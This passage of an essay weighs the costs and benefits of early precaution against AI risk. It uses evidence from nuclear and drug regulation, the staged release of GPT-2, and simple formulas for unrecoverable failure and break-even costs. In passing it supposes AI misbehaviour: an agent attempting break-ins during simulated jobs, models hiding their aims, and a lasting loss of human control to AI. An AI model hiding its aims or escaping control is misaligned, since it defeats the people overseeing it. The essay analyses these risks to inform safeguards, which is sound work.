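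These tests all use failures that people can survive and count, so they can only build confidence in the methods before developers rely on them for worse failures. The most informative result would be an outside review that reached METR's verdict for a different reason. Reviewers would have to conclude that a model could cause a catastrophe but that its safeguards and training kept the risk low, and defend this conclusion with evidence that other experts were free to challenge.

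## What acting early costs and when waiting makes sense

Audits, staged trials and safety cases take time and money, and delaying a useful product can also do harm. The best evidence on these drawbacks comes from nuclear power and medicines, where economists have tried to measure how strict rules affected each industry.

### Nuclear plants that cost more or never opened

American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). That paper cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, to new regulation. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, reports in *It's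 the Regulation, Stupid* that reactors under construction during the accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The last two figures come from a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse that study of using data selectively and leaving out interest on loans. Leaving out interest probably understates the cost of the delays, so this part of the criticism does not help defenders of the rules. A bigger problem with blaming the rules is that much else changed in the same years.

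*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the increase in the cost of a standard plant between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules required more of this work, but poor management also contributed. Construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. In a survey at six plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of the lost time.

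The researchers could estimate the effect of safety rules only for the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Interruptions by inspectors and other safety staff accounted for about 30% of that increase. Safety also influenced some design changes, so its total share was probably larger. The Institute for Progress applies the 30% figure to whole plants, which the research doesn't support.

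Part of the cost of making nuclear plants safer came from acting late. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calls new safety requirements for half-built plants the best-documented cause of rising costs. According to the Institute for Progress, early designs ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault in California. When regulators learned of a new danger, builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. The same rules would have cost less if regulators had written them before construction began, so these overruns are partly an argument against waiting to write rules until dangers are discovered.

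Closing nuclear plants over safety concerns harmed some people who lived near coal-fired power stations. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied two nuclear plants that the Tennessee Valley Authority shut in 1985, when regulators were inspecting reactors more strictly because of Three Mile Island. Coal replaced the lost electricity one for one. Where the extra smoke raised particle pollution above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, birth weight fell by roughly 134 grams. But the nuclear plants did have serious safety problems. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at one plant in four years, and a review of the other indicated that its reactors could not be shut down safely in an accident.

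Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the nuclear plants that countries never built because of Chernobyl. They estimate that the resulting air pollution took 318 million years of life worldwide. Their paper is preliminary, and they warn readers not to take the number literally. They could not quantify the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down. But they found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that these reactors have more accidents. The reaction to Chernobyl may therefore have made some of the remaining plants more dangerous.

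Nobody has established whether the American rules were worth their cost. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, says their cost-effectiveness is unknown and notes that some responded to real events, such as a 1975 fire at an Alabama plant.

### Drugs that arrived late or not at all

The law that Congress passed in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, had a clearer downside. By 1976 a new drug took most of a decade to develop instead of a couple of years, and cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, based on drug sales and spending on doctors, predicted about 41 a year without the law.

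Peltzman's evidence suggests that the missing drugs were not mostly useless. Using evaluations by hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, he found that ineffective drugs were a small share of the total before 1962 and remained so afterwards. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their medicines.

Peltzman blamed the law for the entire decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that companies might also have been running out of easy discoveries, or that thalidomide might have frightened doctors and manufacturers. They compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend,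 they estimated that the American law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. This is better evidence than Peltzman's, because Britain had its own thalidomide births, so a scare alone should have affected its companies too.

The law's benefits are harder to measure. Some drug researchers, quoted by the Cato Institute (2024), argue that the law's requirements would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Peltzman admitted that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. This is a serious gap because preventing rare disasters is the main reason for such a law. The gap also matters for unusually beneficial products. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that approving vaccines faster in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, so delay can do the most harm when the product would itself prevent a disaster.

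### The language model OpenAI held back

AI's best-known early precaution required a much smaller sacrifice. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text, but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive text automatically. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the largest had about 1.5 billion. OpenAI's researchers wrote that staggering the releases would give them time to analyse the risks and apply what they learned from small models to larger ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. By August OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters, and it said that evidence of malicious use could still change its plans for the largest (OpenAI, 2019).

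OpenAI published the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Many people came to see the original warning as excessive. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them itself.

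OpenAI probably overestimated the danger, but the delay lasted nine months, and then anyone could get the model. The more lasting harm may have been to OpenAI's credibility, because people who remember a false alarm can more easily dismiss the next warning. Developers can reduce that harm by stating beforehand what evidence would lead them to release a model.

### How many failures people could survive

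The case for waiting depends on how often a serious failure would be unrecoverable. Suppose that each one has the same probability *q* of being unrecoverable, whatever happened before. The chance of surviving *N* of them is then

(1 − *q*)^*N*

The values of *q* below are illustrations, since nobody knows the real one for AI.

| *q* | Chance of surviving 10 failures | Chance of surviving 50 failures |
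|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

Aviation could learn from thousands of crashes because no crash could destroy humanity. If each disaster had a 10% chance of doing so, a society that expected to need to learn from ten disasters would probably not survive all ten.

The formula assumes that *q* stays constant, but *q* can fall as developers learn from failures and rise as models grow more powerful. If *q* began at 10% and halved after each failure, the chance of surviving ten failures would be about 81% instead of 35%, and most of the remaining danger would come from the first two. If *q* instead began at 1% and doubled after each failure, the chance of surviving six would be about 49%. Relying on experience therefore requires safety knowledge to improve faster than the models' ability to do harm. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try is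 an extreme version of the second case, in which *q* jumps instead of doubling.

### The rule of three

A developer might reply that its models have never had a serious failure. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record proves. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

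(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. It works well for more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

The imaginary company that wanted to sell an AI agent ran it on 20,000 simulated jobs. Even if the agent had never tried to break into anything in any of them, its true rate of attempts could have been as high as 3 in 20,000. At that rate, it would make 90 attempts over the 600,000 jobs the company expected in six months. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need three million jobs without an attempt.

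The rule applies only to trials like those already run. A million harmless conversations are weak evidence about the safety of an agent that controls a power grid, or of a stronger model. If each generation of models counted as one trial, ten generations without a catastrophe would rule out only a rate above about 26% per generation, and even that limit would hold only if the generations were alike.

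People can also err on the side of caution by treating 3/*n*, which is an upper limit, as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits, as they might when multiplying the numbers in a safety case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means estimating the risk from whatever else is known about the danger, then updating that estimate with the clean record. For a decision about cost, the company should use the updated estimate and say how uncertain it is.

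### A break-even rule

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In symbols, act early if

*C* < *p* × *r* × [*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *M*]

Here *C* is the full cost of the precaution, including benefits it delays and any new dangers it creates. The probability of a serious failure without the precaution is *p*, and *r* is the fraction of that probability the precaution removes. As before, *q* is the share of serious failures that would be unrecoverable. *L* is the loss from an unrecoverable failure, and *M* is the loss from a recoverable one.

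Suppose that *p* is 20%, *r* is 25%, *q* is 1% and *M* is $10 billion. Let *L* be $100 trillion, which is a little less than the world produces in a year and far too low for human extinction. The precaution is then worth taking at any cost below

0.20 × 0.25 × (0.01 × $100 trillion + 0.99 × $10 billion) ≈ $50 billion

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. All the numbers are invented.

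| Input | Range | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability of a serious failure | 10% to 40% | $25 billion to $101 billion |
| *r*, reduction from the precaution | 10% to 50% | $20 billion to $101 billion |
| *M*, recoverable loss | $1 billion to $100 billion | $50 billion to $55 billion |
| *L*, unrecoverable loss | $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion | $5.5 billion to $500 billion |
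| *q*, unrecoverable share | 0.01% to 10% | $1 billion to $500 billion |

The unrecoverable share has the largest effect because its plausible values vary so widely. *L* matters nearly as much, but most people who argue about AI agree that extinction would be an immense loss. They disagree about whether an AI failure could cause it. More data on ordinary accidents would improve the estimates of *p* and *M* without settling that dispute.

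Even if *q* were zero, the precaution would be worth up to $500 million. Developers can therefore justify many cheap measures, such as monitoring their own tests, without believing that AI could kill everyone. The dispute about extinction matters for expensive measures, such as a long halt to development.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but waiting for better evidence can be the best choice if the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm and the precaution will still work then. However, the nuclear industry's experience suggests that *C* may rise during the wait, as companies build more things that they would have to change.

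### Tiny probabilities and dangerous precautions

If *L* is large enough, the rule justifies any expense, however small *q* is. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger promises you an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. By the same arithmetic, you should hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough.

One reply is that people can imagine vast losses from stopping AI as well as from continuing. Stopping might remove the only means of defeating some future plague, so a tiny probability with no evidence behind it cannot settle the question. A better reply is to ask how the disaster would happen and then test that mechanism. Physicists did this before the first atomic explosion, when they calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The equivalent for AI is to test whether models hide their aims and whether safeguards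 hold against stronger models.

The objection also has less force if the probability is not tiny. Even Christiano sees a good chance that AI systems will irreversibly disempower humanity. Someone who accepts a risk of several per cent has an ordinary reason to want protection, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. But such estimates rest on judgement, so opponents can reasonably reject the number while agreeing that a risk of that size would justify protection.

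Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. Sunstein points out that both regulating and doing nothing might cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option. He thinks people fail to notice this because they focus on vivid dangers and overlook the ones that precaution creates. Wildavsky had made a similar complaint about risks that regulators merely move elsewhere. The smaller babies born near Tennessee Valley coal plants are an example of such a risk.

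Sunstein's argument defeats the strong principle but not the break-even rule, because *C* includes the harm that precaution does. People who propose a precaution must therefore look for that harm as carefully as they look for the danger. For a pause in AI development, they would have to count the patients who might have benefited from medicines that AI would have helped discover, and consider whether less careful developers would take the lead.

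Sunstein himself accepts special caution against catastrophes in some circumstances. Extinction is irreversible, whereas society can later correct an excessive precaution, for example by repealing a drug law or restarting a reactor, although this does not help the people who have already died. This difference justifies some extra caution about unrecoverable failures, but not unlimited caution.

### Which failures can be left to experience

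Developers can wait for a failure to happen and learn from it if it does limited harm, somebody will notice it, and they can withdraw or repair the system afterwards. Most wrong answers, failed tasks and badly designed products meet these conditions. GPT-2 probably did too. The sepsis tool meets them only if someone compares its results across many patients.

An engineered pandemic does not meet the conditions for waiting, even if most people survive it. Suppose such a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% probability, which a safeguard would reduce by a quarter. The safeguard is then worth up to $25 billion when *q* is zero. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic also calls for foresight, because it cannot be undone.

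Nobody could correct a lasting loss of control to AI systems, so developers cannot wait to learn from one. Deciding what to do is hardest when a model might or might not be capable of taking control. A clean record with weaker models cannot show that the new model is safe, for the reasons behind the rule of three, so developers need evidence about its abilities and safeguards before they run it freely.

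Engineers can also make some failures safe to learn from, as they did with the containment building at Three Mile Island. But they have to build the containment before the failure, and for AI they have to show that it will hold against a system stronger than any they have tested.
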